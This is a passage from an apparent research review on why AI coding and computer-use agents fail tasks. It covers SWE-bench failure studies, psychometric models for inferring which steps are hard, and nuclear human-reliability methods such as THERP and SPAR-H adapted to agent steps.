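Failed runs show the same shift away from localization. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) classified failures on 150 issues by hand. All three systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Localization errors appeared in 51% of the issues that Agentless failed to solve. For the other two systems, both agents, about half of the failed issues contained an error in testing and revising the patch, such as misreading a test result or repeatedly making nearly the same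 edit. One failed issue could contain several kinds of error.

For OpenHands, one of the two agents, the share of failures at the testing and revising stage rose from 27% on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones, while failures to locate the bug generally became less common. If finding the bug were what made hard tasks hard, failures to locate it should have become more common.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. All 19 failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks. Twelve of those 55 needed changes to at most ten lines in one file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take under an hour. The best agent found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten, but solved none of them.

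In ten of the twelve, Mehtiyev and Assunção concluded that the agent made its change in the wrong layer of the program. One bug made the plotting library matplotlib double a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent opened the right file and understood the doubling. It then edited four files of display code to prevent the doubling, while the reference patch changed three lines so that the program saved the original resolution.

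In failures like this, the agent opens the right file but edits a different one. This counts as looking in the wrong place if the score depends on which files the agent edited, but as choosing the wrong fix if it depends on which files the agent opened. Some of the 68 SWE-agent runs that missed a reference file may have failed in the same way.

That suggests the deciding step may instead be working out why the bug happens. Shi and colleagues tested this too, by giving Luna a short description of the bug's cause, written by another agent that had access to the reference patch.

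| Tasks | No hint | Function or class | Cause | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| Verified, with location clues removed from the issues | 68.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
| Multimodal (issues with images) | 33.3% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| Pro | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

The cause helped more than the location on every set except Pro. Its benefit is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because an explanation written from the correct patch can hint at the fix even if it contains no instructions. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) avoids this problem by having the system run tests that reproduce the bugs and diagnose them itself. It beat two ordinary agents by 2.0 and 3.9 points on Verified and by 8.0 to 8.9 on Pro, but cost more to run.

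So diagnosis seems more likely than localization to be a critical step. But even with both hints, Luna failed a fifth of the Verified tasks and nearly half of the Pro tasks. Most of its failures must have other causes, such as a badly written patch or a missed requirement.

### Long runs and hard tasks

The study of 19 agents also found, as mentioned earlier, that longer runs fail less often after controlling for task difficulty. Without that adjustment, every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but every agent also took more steps on harder tasks.

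They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. Successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs, and this held for 63% of the tasks. If each extra step simply added another chance of a fatal slip, longer runs should have failed more often on the same task too.

Agents that read more code before their first edit tended to have higher success rates, as did those that spent more of their steps on testing. But this comparison is between different agents, and stronger models may both work this way and write better patches, so the result doesn't show that making a weak agent take more steps would help it. Still, it shows that the number of steps in a run is a poor measure of how much risk the agent has faced.

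An agent's model mostly determined which tasks it failed. Two agents using Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolds had the same result on 93% of tasks. With success rates of 78% and 79%, they would have agreed on about 67% if their results had been independent. Random slips can't easily explain such consistent failures, but one hard step and a task that is hard throughout would explain them equally well.

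### What SWE-bench can't settle

SWE-bench Verified probably makes bugs look easier to find than they are in unfamiliar code. Tamoyan and colleagues gave a model issues with the file and module names removed, and no access to the code. It still identified 58% of the reference files, and more than 85% for the popular libraries scikit-learn and requests, evidently because it knew these projects from training. When Shi and colleagues removed the location clues from the issues, the benefit of naming the files rose from 0.8 to 4.0 points. Finding the bug might therefore matter more in private code. The small gain on Pro is some evidence against this, since Pro uses projects whose licences make them less likely to appear in training data.

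The tests accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a finding that, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI, which had created the Verified subset, said in February 2026 that the subset had lost its value. OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

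Tests that reject correct solutions are a particular problem for a study of failures, because as agents improve and solve the tasks with sound tests, the faulty tasks make up a growing share of the unsolved ones. Some of the twelve small bugs that no agent fixed may have faulty tests. If a test accepts a change in only one layer of the program, a valid fix in another layer would look like poor judgment.

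### When nobody has reported the bug

In all these tasks, a person has already noticed a problem and described it. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such descriptions. The agents had to find and fix as many as they could of 4,068 known bugs in 100 codebases. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of them. Agents may have done more useful work than this figure shows, because they got no credit for fixing real bugs that weren't on the list.

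On 20 of the codebases, with 684 bugs, the researchers gave Sol different kinds of help:

| Help given to Sol | Bugs fixed |
| --- | --- |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% |
| File names and line ranges | 19.2% |
| File names and line ranges, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% |
| The original bug reports | 75.3% |

Giving Sol the file names roughly doubled its unaided rate, and giving it the line ranges nearly doubled the rate again. The bug reports helped far more. Noticing that the code misbehaves, and how, clearly decides most outcomes here, more than finding the right lines does. Lieret and colleagues had kept only bugs that three language models agreed an agent could discover from the code and its documentation, and human reviewers agreed with the models on nearly all of a sample of 50.

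Handling many bugs in one run added a separate difficulty. A fix counts only if the project's original tests still pass, so one careless edit can invalidate the other fixes. The agent may think less about each bug, as models did when given several questions in one prompt. Giving each bug its own run removed both problems and doubled Sol's success rate. But even when given the exact lines, Sol still fixed only about half as many bugs as it did from the reports.

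## Can the difficulty of hidden steps be inferred from pass or fail results?

Giving an agent the answer to a suspected step takes many new runs, and someone has to know which step to suspect. Inferring the hard steps from published scores would take much less work. Psychometrics, the study of mental testing, has long dealt with a similar problem, because an exam question may need several skills but get a single mark. Its methods can estimate how hard the separate parts are, but they usually need more information than the marks contain.

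### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question, or item, a difficulty, b. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, 95% if it exceeds it by three, and 27% if it falls one unit short. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed grid of results most likely.

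In AI evaluations, the agents are the test-takers and the tasks are the items. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits a Rasch model to 250 security tasks that every agent attempted four times. The difficulty of 66 tasks exceeds the strongest agent's ability, so its predicted chance of success on each is below 50%. Nguyen and Fithian, and separately Moss, fit models from the same family to METR's data.

A single difficulty per task describes agents' results well. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a Rasch model, which gives each agent one ability and each task one difficulty, scored an AUC of 0.937 on the results used to fit it. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen successful attempt than to a randomly chosen failed one, and guessing scores 0.5.

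This good fit is compatible with the view that a few hard steps decide the outcome. If an agent almost never fails any step but one, the success curve for the whole task is nearly the same as the curve for that step, and b measures that step's difficulty. But b can be just as high for a task that is hard throughout.

### Skills that add up and skills that multiply

Suppose that fixing a bug takes two skills, searching and diagnosis. In a compensatory model, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other:

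P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

where d is the difficulty of the task. In a conjunctive model, the agent needs both skills, and their separate chances multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose one agent has an ability of 1 in both searching and diagnosis, and another has 3 in searching and −1 in diagnosis. Under the compensatory model, they have the same chance of passing every task, because both pairs add up to 2. Under the conjunctive model, if both parts of a task have difficulty 0, the first agent has a 53% chance of passing and the second has a 26% chance.

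Susan Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson, introduced the conjunctive version in 1980 as the multicomponent latent trait model. It is the product rule, with each step's probability of success depending on the agent's ability at that step and the step's difficulty. It assumes that, for a given agent and task, success on one step doesn't change the chance of success on another.

Take an agent with an ability of 1 on all three components of a task, whose difficulties are −2, −2 and 1. Its chance of success is

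σ(3) × σ(3) × σ(0) = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.45

The table shows how this changes as the agent improves. It also includes a compensatory model, with d set so that it starts at the same point, and a pure weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest of the three probabilities.

| Change in ability | Product | Weakest link | Compensatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| One unit more on both easy components | 48% | 50% | 86% |
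| One unit more on the hard component | 66% | 73% | 69% |

Under the product rule, improving the hard component by one unit helps far more than improving both easy components by one unit each. Under the compensatory model, improving the two easy components helps more, because only the total improvement matters, and it is two units instead of one.

The weakest-link rule gives a result close to the product rule's here because one component is much harder than the others. With many components it can be far off, because it ignores how many there are. It would give a success rate of 98.62% for profile A, which has 50 steps at 98.62%, and 80% for profile B, which has three hard steps, but both profiles succeed half the time. The rule is exact only if any run that would get the hardest step right also gets all the others right.

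Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use a formula that covers the range between averaging and the weakest link. If an agent's ability exceeds an item's K demands by the margins m₁ to m_K, the combined margin is

z = −(1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

Apart from a constant, the chance of success is σ(z). When τ is close to zero, z is the average margin, and when τ is very large, z is the smallest margin. The three-component task has margins of 3, 3 and 0, so its chance of success is 88% using the average, 50% using the smallest, and 73% using τ = 1, the value they chose.

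This formula suits a question that draws on several abilities better than it suits a chain of steps. Extra steps in a chain can only create more chances to fail, but because the formula divides by K, adding easy demands raises the predicted chance of success. For example, three more demands at a margin of 3 raise it from 73% to 83%.

### Missing skills, slips and guesses

The DINA model, which Brian Junker and Klaas Sijtsma described in 2001, is conjunctive in a stricter way. It assumes that a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it. Let η be 1 if the test-taker has every skill that the item needs, and 0 otherwise. Then

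P = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here s is the item's slip rate, the chance of failing despite having all the skills, and g is its guess rate, the chance of succeeding while lacking at least one. If s is 10% and g is 20%, someone with every skill succeeds 90% of the time, and anyone else succeeds 20% of the time, whether they lack one skill or all of them.

When DINA is applied to agents, a missing skill corresponds to an impossible step, and s covers every failure on a task within the agent's abilities. DINA can therefore separate missing skills from unreliable performance. But it can't show whether the unreliability is spread over many steps or confined to one, and neither can repeated runs of one task.

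### What whole-task results leave open

In principle, results from agents of different ability contain some information about hidden steps, because the success curve of a conjunctive task depends on how its difficulty is divided among the steps. Suppose one ability governs every step of profiles A and B, and we compare an agent that passes each profile half the time with slightly weaker and slightly stronger agents.

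| Agent's ability | Success in A | Success in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit lower | 16% | 20% |
| As before | 50% | 50% |
| One unit higher | 77% | 76% |

Even if the weaker agent's ability were known exactly, it would take about 350 runs for the four-point gap to reach two standard errors. In practice, the abilities are estimated from the same kind of results, and a model that also lets the steepness of each task's curve vary could account for the gap. A perfectly measured curve still wouldn't show which steps were hard, because the product of the steps' success probabilities is the same in any order.

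When agents have several separate skills, we can infer even less from whole-task results. An agent that passes 45% of tasks needing both search and diagnosis might succeed at 90% of the searches and 50% of the diagnoses, or the reverse, or 67% of each. Two kinds of extra information can distinguish these cases.

One way to measure the difficulty of hidden steps is to record a separate result for each subtask. If the agent finds the faulty code in 90% of cases and correctly explains 50% of the faults it is shown, the product rule predicts success on 45% of complete repairs. Comparing this prediction with the actual rate also tests the rule.

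However, subtasks can be easier alone than as part of a larger task, as Li and colleagues found with combined questions. *STaD* (2026) gives language models help with parts of a problem to find the earliest skill at which their reasoning fails. It describes skills that work alone but fail when the model has to coordinate them with others. No single skill blocked most problems, though translating word problems into mathematics was the most common obstacle on a set of hard maths questions.

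The other kind of information is a table of the skills each task needs, called a Q-matrix. If some tasks need only search, others only diagnosis, and others both, the results on each kind limit the possible explanations for the results on the others. If the two skills always appeared together, their effects could not be separated.

Prunty and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in simulations with 20 artificial agents whose abilities they knew. Under averaging, the three capabilities required by at least 99% of items were the hardest to estimate, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.73 between true and estimated ability. The correlations were 0.81 to 0.89 for the three capabilities required by half the items or fewer. This gap disappeared at τ = 1, presumably because an agent's weakest capability then had more influence on each result.

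*Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) reports that conjunctive models are still harder to fit than compensatory ones. It cites a simulation in which Buchholz and Hartig generated answers from a conjunctive model and fitted a compensatory model to them. The fitted model significantly underestimated the test-takers' skills.

### When the table is wrong

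Experts have traditionally built these tables by hand, which *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes as the main obstacle to using such models widely. Statisticians can also estimate a table from the answers. *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) gives a method for estimating the table in DINA when the slip and guess rates are unknown, but its guarantees are for large samples.

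If the table omits a skill that a task requires, failures caused by that skill lower the agent's scores on other skills. Suppose a table lists search as the only skill needed to fix a bug. An agent that always finds the right file but often misunderstands the bug will then get a low search score, and the model will wrongly predict that the agent struggles to find files. Such a table would have given GPT-5.6 Luna too low a search score, because Luna nearly always opened a correct file on SWE-bench Verified but failed about a quarter of the tasks.

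This happened when *Position* (2025) applied DINA to seven open language models. The table linked movie-recommendation questions to a social skill, so DINA could explain poor answers only by lowering the score for that skill. A second model added world knowledge to the required skills, which allowed another explanation.

Language models can now draw up the tables too. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills needed for 9,523 questions, then grouped similar skills to get a final list of 100. Three human annotators checked 780 of the links between skills and questions and rejected about one in six by majority vote.

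Using the table made the skill estimates much more stable. When Arda and colleagues retrained their model, its estimates of each skill correlated at 0.96 between runs. For a rival model that learned its own dimensions, the correlation was about zero, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated one run's dimensions to match the other's. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a faulty table would produce similar errors every time.

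### How well these models predict AI results

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to coding agents, treating an agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and its scaffold's. This makes the Rasch model compensatory on the agent's side, since a better scaffold can make up for a weaker language model, but each task still has only one difficulty. They predicted the difficulty of new tasks from a language model's ratings and a numerical summary of each task's text.

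On new tasks from four benchmarks, the AUC was 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. It dropped to about 0.7 on two benchmarks the model had not seen. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the problem statement alone gave an AUC of 0.79, and adding the tests, the reference solution and the state of the code raised it to 0.85. Much of what makes a coding task hard may therefore be difficult to see from its description.

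In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science, and on how hard the answer was to guess. For each of 15 language models, they trained a program to predict success from these ratings. Each program learned from the data how the demands combine, so it was neither strictly compensatory nor strictly conjunctive. The programs' average AUC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

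They also tried simple formulas that combined a separate chance of success for each demand. The geometric mean ranks questions in the same order as the product rule, so the two have the same AUC. For GPT-4o, that AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary average and 0.83 for a formula between the two means. Differences this small are weak evidence about how skills combine.

One of the 18 demands is volume, the difficulty of doing a lot of work even when each part is simple. For example, ten easy sums marked as one question are harder than one sum, although they need no more mathematical skill. Small slips would appear in a demand profile as volume. Volume was not among the six features that mattered most for prediction, but the test used questions rather than long agent tasks.

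Good predictions also don't prove that the ratings measure the right skills, because the program reached an AUC of 0.74 on familiar questions even when it used only volume, how unusual the question was, and how hard the answer was to guess.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules most directly, using language models' answers to 1,040 planning questions. A conjunctive model with two skills predicted held-out answers with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for both a two-skill compensatory model and a model with a single ability. One skill was working out which actions were possible and what they would do, and the other was working out which situations a plan could reach or must pass through. The first skill improved with larger language models and more reasoning, while the second hardly improved.

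However, the comparison was unfair to compensatory models. Huang and colleagues' version added the two abilities with equal weight on every question, so only their total mattered and it was effectively a single-ability model. A standard compensatory model would let some questions depend more on one ability and others more on the other. Their results support two separate abilities, but they don't show that the abilities multiply.

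| Source | How skills combine | Test of the predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ge and colleagues | One difficulty per task | AUC of 0.76 to 0.84 on new tasks |
| Zhou and colleagues | Learned from the data | AUC of 0.81 on new tasks |
| Arda and colleagues | Learned from the data, using a skill table | AUC of 0.72 on new questions |
| Huang and colleagues | Conjunctive | 86% accuracy on held-out answers, not new tasks |
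| Prunty and colleagues | Between averaging and the weakest link | Combination rule tested only on simulated agents |

The AUCs come from different tasks and systems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In Arda and colleagues' comparison, the rival method without a skill table predicted new questions slightly better, with an AUC of 0.75, but it was less interpretable.

### Tasks that people find easy

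Human working time is also a poor guide to which steps an agent will find hard. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, contains 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent tested, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them.

The researchers compared the human times with the average partial scores of five models. They called a task easy for agents if the score was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

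| Time for a skilled person | Easy for agents | Hard for agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 minutes | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Over 2 hours | Not stated | 76.3% |

Long tasks were usually hard for agents, and few of the short ones were easy for them. The percentages imply that only nine tasks took people under 30 minutes, so the 11.1% is one task and the 44.4% is four. Still, one booking task shows how a step that adds almost nothing to the human time can determine whether an agent succeeds. A pop-up kept moving around the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent working from screenshots clicked where it had been a moment earlier.

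*OSWorld 2.0* also records more than a pass or a fail, running an average of 27 checks on each task's final state. The best agent's average partial score was 54.8%. If it had passed each check independently about 55% of the time, it would almost never have completed a whole task. It completed one in five, so the passed checks cluster within tasks, either because some tasks are much easier than others or because many checks depend on the same few steps.

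For three models, the researchers also labelled how each run dealt with challenges such as conflicting records or messages that arrived during the task. A run could handle a challenge, fail because of it, or leave it untested, for instance because the agent had already failed for another reason. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show which challenges went untested, and a run that fails before reaching a step gives no direct evidence of how hard that step is.

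## Can risky steps be named in advance? Methods from safety engineering

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants can't learn much from final outcomes either, because serious accidents are too rare to show which operator action is most likely to go wrong. Instead, they list the steps of a procedure in advance, give each one a probability of error, and calculate the chance that the whole procedure fails. This method, called human reliability analysis, treats operators' actions like components of the plant. It is part of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of a plant's components.

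### THERP, from procedure to probability

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Alan Swain and colleagues worked on it in the 1960s for nuclear weapons assembly. Swain and Guttmann described the version for power plants in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. A companion guide by Bell and Swain (1983), *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, explains how to apply it.

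The work starts with a task analysis. Analysts visit the plant and ask operators to talk or walk them through a procedure until they understand it almost well enough to do it themselves. They then break the procedure into small units of physical or mental work and list the likely errors in each, such as skipping it or doing it wrong. They rarely consider actions outside the procedure. An analyst might note that an operator could turn the wrong switch, but usually not which switch or what would happen.

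By then, other engineers have marked the actions that affect vital equipment. In Bell and Swain's example, a response to a small leak of reactor coolant, these actions are called "critical steps". The phrase has a different meaning for agents, because here an action that affects vital equipment is critical even if operators almost never get it wrong.

Next, the analysts draw an event tree. Each possible error is a fork, with success on one branch and failure on the other. The forks follow the order of the procedure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence of events. If every error is fatal, only one path leads to success and the tree reduces to the product rule. A tree can also include errors that don't cause the plant to fail.

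The probabilities, known as nominal human error probabilities, come from tables in the handbook. For example, the chance of omitting an item from a short checklist with boxes to tick is 0.001, rising to 0.003 if the list has more than ten items. Each value has a range meant to run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of real situations, but Swain and Guttmann set these ranges by judgement. The values assume normal working conditions and qualified operators with at least six months in the job.

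Analysts then adjust each probability to account for performance-shaping factors, which are features of the situation that make errors more or less likely. They move the probability towards the top of its range if a plant's controls are badly labelled, and may lower it if the plant's system for tagging equipment is unusually good.

They also adjust for dependence, because an operator who has just made one error may be more likely to make the next. Finally, they consider recovery. If an operator leaves a valve closed with probability 0.003 and a later check misses the error one time in ten, the chance of an uncorrected error is 0.0003. Bell and Swain suggest leaving recovery out of the first calculation because it can only lower the risk. A sequence that already looks harmless without it needs no further work.

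### How much a second check is worth

Dependence can matter more than the error rates themselves. THERP has five levels of it. Let k be the chance of an error on a step if the steps were independent. After an error on the previous step, the chance becomes

d + (1 − d) × k

where d is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. Analysts choose the level by considering how closely the two actions are related in function, place and time.

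Suppose two people check the same work and each would miss 1% of errors if working alone.

| Dependence | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Errors that both miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 51% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Under moderate dependence, the second checker misses about 15% of what the first one missed. Cutting its own miss rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers that figure only from 15.1% to 14.4%, because it can never go below one in seven. Making the second check less dependent on the first would reduce the misses far more.

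These formulas are precise, but the values of d are not based on data. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented basis for these values and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate d from experiments. Student operators raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, and the researchers counted how often an error on one action followed an error on an earlier one. Professionals made too few errors on the simplified simulator to provide useful data. The estimates for the eight pairs of actions they list range from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two runs, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed.

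The estimates are also probably too high. Yang and Park needed an error rate that excluded any dependence between actions. They could not get one from their data, so they borrowed a standard value of 0.001. But the students failed one of these actions in 33% of runs. With 33% as the baseline, the estimated dependence of that action on an earlier one falls from 53% to about 30%. This correction may be too large, because the 33% includes some failures that earlier errors helped to cause.

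In their regression, dependence was weaker when two actions took place in different windows of the display, as one would expect, but stronger when they involved different kinds of thinking, which THERP's usual reasoning might not predict. Yang and Park suggest that such pairs are often two phases of one job, such as diagnosing a fault and then acting on the diagnosis.

### A diagnosis under pressure

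A full THERP analysis takes a great deal of work, and later methods are quicker. HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Jerry Williams introduced in the mid-1980s, replaces the detailed tables with a few generic types of task. The error probability is 0.0004 for a familiar, well-designed routine, for example, and 0.55 for an unfamiliar task done at speed. The analyst picks a type and then multiplies its probability by a factor for each condition that makes errors likelier:

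1 + (M − 1) × p

Here M is the most the condition can multiply the error probability by, and p is the analyst's judgement of how fully the condition applies. For a shortage of time, M is 11. If the task has a basic error probability of 0.003 and the analyst puts p at 0.5, the factor is 6 and the error probability rises to 0.018. An analyst who chose 0.2 would get 0.009, and one who chose 0.8 would get 0.027.

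SPAR-H, which Gertman, Blackman and colleagues published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2005, is simpler still. It starts from two error probabilities, 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. Analysts multiply these by factors for available time, stress, complexity, experience, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty and how the work is organised.

Suppose a procedure has one diagnosis and nine actions, and any error is fatal. The diagnosis has a base error probability of 0.01. Barely adequate time multiplies this by 10 and high stress doubles the result, giving 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2. The nine actions together add 0.009, so the diagnosis accounts for 0.2 / 0.209, or about 96%, of the summed error probability.

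| Conditions during the diagnosis | Error probability of the diagnosis | Its share of the sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 1% | 53% |
| High stress | 2% | 69% |
| Barely adequate time | 10% | 92% |
| Both | 20% | 96% |

So the same ten steps can look like a mixture of slips and one harder step, or like a procedure whose outcome depends mostly on a single step. Much depends on which steps the pressure affects. If the stress also doubled the error rate of every action, the diagnosis would still account for 92%. If time were just as short for the actions, all ten steps would have the same multiplier of 20, and the diagnosis's share would return to 53%.

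Simple multiplication can produce impossible results. If the procedures for the diagnosis were also poor, its error probability would be multiplied by a further 5 and reach 100%. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors, which gives about 50% here. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that the manual does not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and traces most of them to THERP, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right.

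### Ranking the steps

Once every step has a probability, engineers can rank the steps with importance measures. One common measure is the share of the total risk that would disappear if a step never failed. Bell and Swain's guide ends with a similar stage, a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one value or assumption and recalculates the whole result.

The ten-step procedure fails 20.7% of the time under pressure. With a perfect diagnosis, it would fail 0.9% of the time, a 96% reduction in risk. Making one of the actions perfect instead would reduce the risk by only 0.4%.

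Another measure, risk achievement worth, is the factor by which the risk grows if a step is certain to fail. Any error in this procedure is fatal, so all ten steps rank equally, with a factor of about 4.8. Improving the diagnosis reduces the risk most, but skipping one of the easy actions is as harmful as getting the diagnosis wrong. The factor differs between steps only when some errors can be repaired or when backup equipment makes up for them.

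When failure is common, the importance values of individual steps also don't add up to their combined effect. In profile B, the 50-step task with three steps at 80%, making one hard step perfect removes 25% of the failures. Making all three perfect removes 95%, more than the 75% expected from adding the three effects. A run saved at one hard step may still fail at another, so part of the benefit of each fix appears only after the other steps have improved too. An engineer who tried one fix at a time could therefore underestimate the benefit of making all three.

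### Starting from how people think

THERP is weakest on the kind of step that dominated the example. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the handbook's probabilities are for rule-following actions, and that there was little information on errors of interpretation and decision. The handbook's newer models of diagnosis had not been validated in plants.

The NRC's current method, IDHEAS, puts more emphasis on thinking. According to the NRC (2021), the Commission asked its staff in 2006 to propose either a single model for the agency or guidance on when to use each model, and the staff chose a single model. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the version for assessing plant events. This version divides what people do into detecting that something needs attention, understanding it, deciding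 on a response, carrying out the response and coordinating with others. An analyst asks how each could fail and which conditions would make failure more likely.

IDHEAS-ECA also separates making a mistake from running out of time. If Pc is the chance of a mistake and Pt is the chance that the operators need more time than they have, then

error probability = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

With a 2% chance of a mistake and a 5% chance of running out of time, the combined chance of failure is 6.9%. Keeping the two chances separate helps when choosing a remedy, since better training might reduce mistakes, while an earlier alarm might make running out of time less likely.

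It also treats dependence differently from THERP. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation for the next action, for instance by leaving operators with less time or a false picture of the plant. The NRC invited public comment on detailed guidance for this in November 2025 (Joshi, 2026, *Comment on Research Information Letter Report*).

### How well the predictions hold up

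The largest test of these methods was the International HRA Empirical Study. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict how operators would perform in simulated accidents. According to the NRC, crews from nuclear plants then went through the same accidents in the Halden simulator in Norway, and independent experts compared the predictions with the crews' performance. One phase covered nine actions after a tube burst in a steam generator. Another, according to the NRC, covered four actions after the steam generators lost their water supply.

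The numerical results were poor. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports an underestimate in one accident scenario and an overestimate in another case. The calculated and experimental results were spread over "close to three digits", presumably a factor approaching 1,000. The quality of an analysis depended heavily on the analyst's knowledge and experience. The methods gave too little guidance, so different analysts approached the same scenario differently.

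That study could not fully separate a method's faults from those of the team using it. In a follow-up at a US plant's simulator, several teams applied each method to the same scenarios, which let the researchers identify the parts of each method that analysts tend to apply differently.

A ranking can remain useful despite larger errors than a probability can, but not errors of this size. In the ten-step example, if the true error rate of the diagnosis is ten times lower than estimated, its share of the risk falls from 96% to 69%, and it is still the most important step. The same happens if the error rates of all the actions are ten times higher than estimated. If both estimates are wrong in these ways, the share falls to 18%, and most failures come from the supposedly easy actions. The diagnosis would still be the riskiest single step, but concentrating on it would leave most of the risk.

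Simulator data can't easily settle such questions, because the errors are rare. If 15 crews all perform an action correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. In 1983, Bell and Swain expected a data bank and simulator exercises to reduce the uncertainty considerably before long. Programmes such as HuREX in South Korea and SACADA in the United States now collect such data, but Yang and Park still had to take their basic error rate from the SPAR-H manual.

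The most useful part of these methods seems to be the task analysis that comes before estimating error rates. A careful analysis can show that two checks rely on the same display, or that an operator has to diagnose a fault in less time than people usually need. Those findings hold whether the error rate is 2% or 20%.

### Applying the methods to AI agents

Researchers have started to apply this field's methods to AI agents, but apparently nobody has published a THERP-style analysis that assigns error probabilities to the steps of an agent's task in advance. Most of the recent work deals with incidents after they happen, with whole systems, or with overall reliability.

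*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adapts methods for investigating human error to trace an incident through a chain of causes, including the agent's training and design, the conditions it worked in and its reasoning errors. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, link agents' weaknesses to well-known kinds of human error and recommend making the surrounding system safe instead of relying on the agent alone. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies probabilistic risk assessment, the wider framework that includes human reliability analysis, to the risks of AI systems as a whole.

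*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to propose twelve metrics for how consistently agents behave, how well they withstand disturbances, how predictably they fail and how severe their errors are. The metrics describe agents over whole tasks, so they can show that an agent is unreliable but not which step is responsible.

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of language-model agents to simulate human operating teams for reliability analysis. The analysis concerns the reliability of the human teams, not of the agents simulating them.

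These methods should suit agents better than people in one respect, because an agent can attempt the same step thousands of times from the same saved state, which a plant's operators cannot do. If an agent's error rate is 0.001, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. Pushkin and Abbé took 50 samples per puzzle move, which was enough to find the moves that a model usually got wrong but not to measure slips as rare as one in 1,000.

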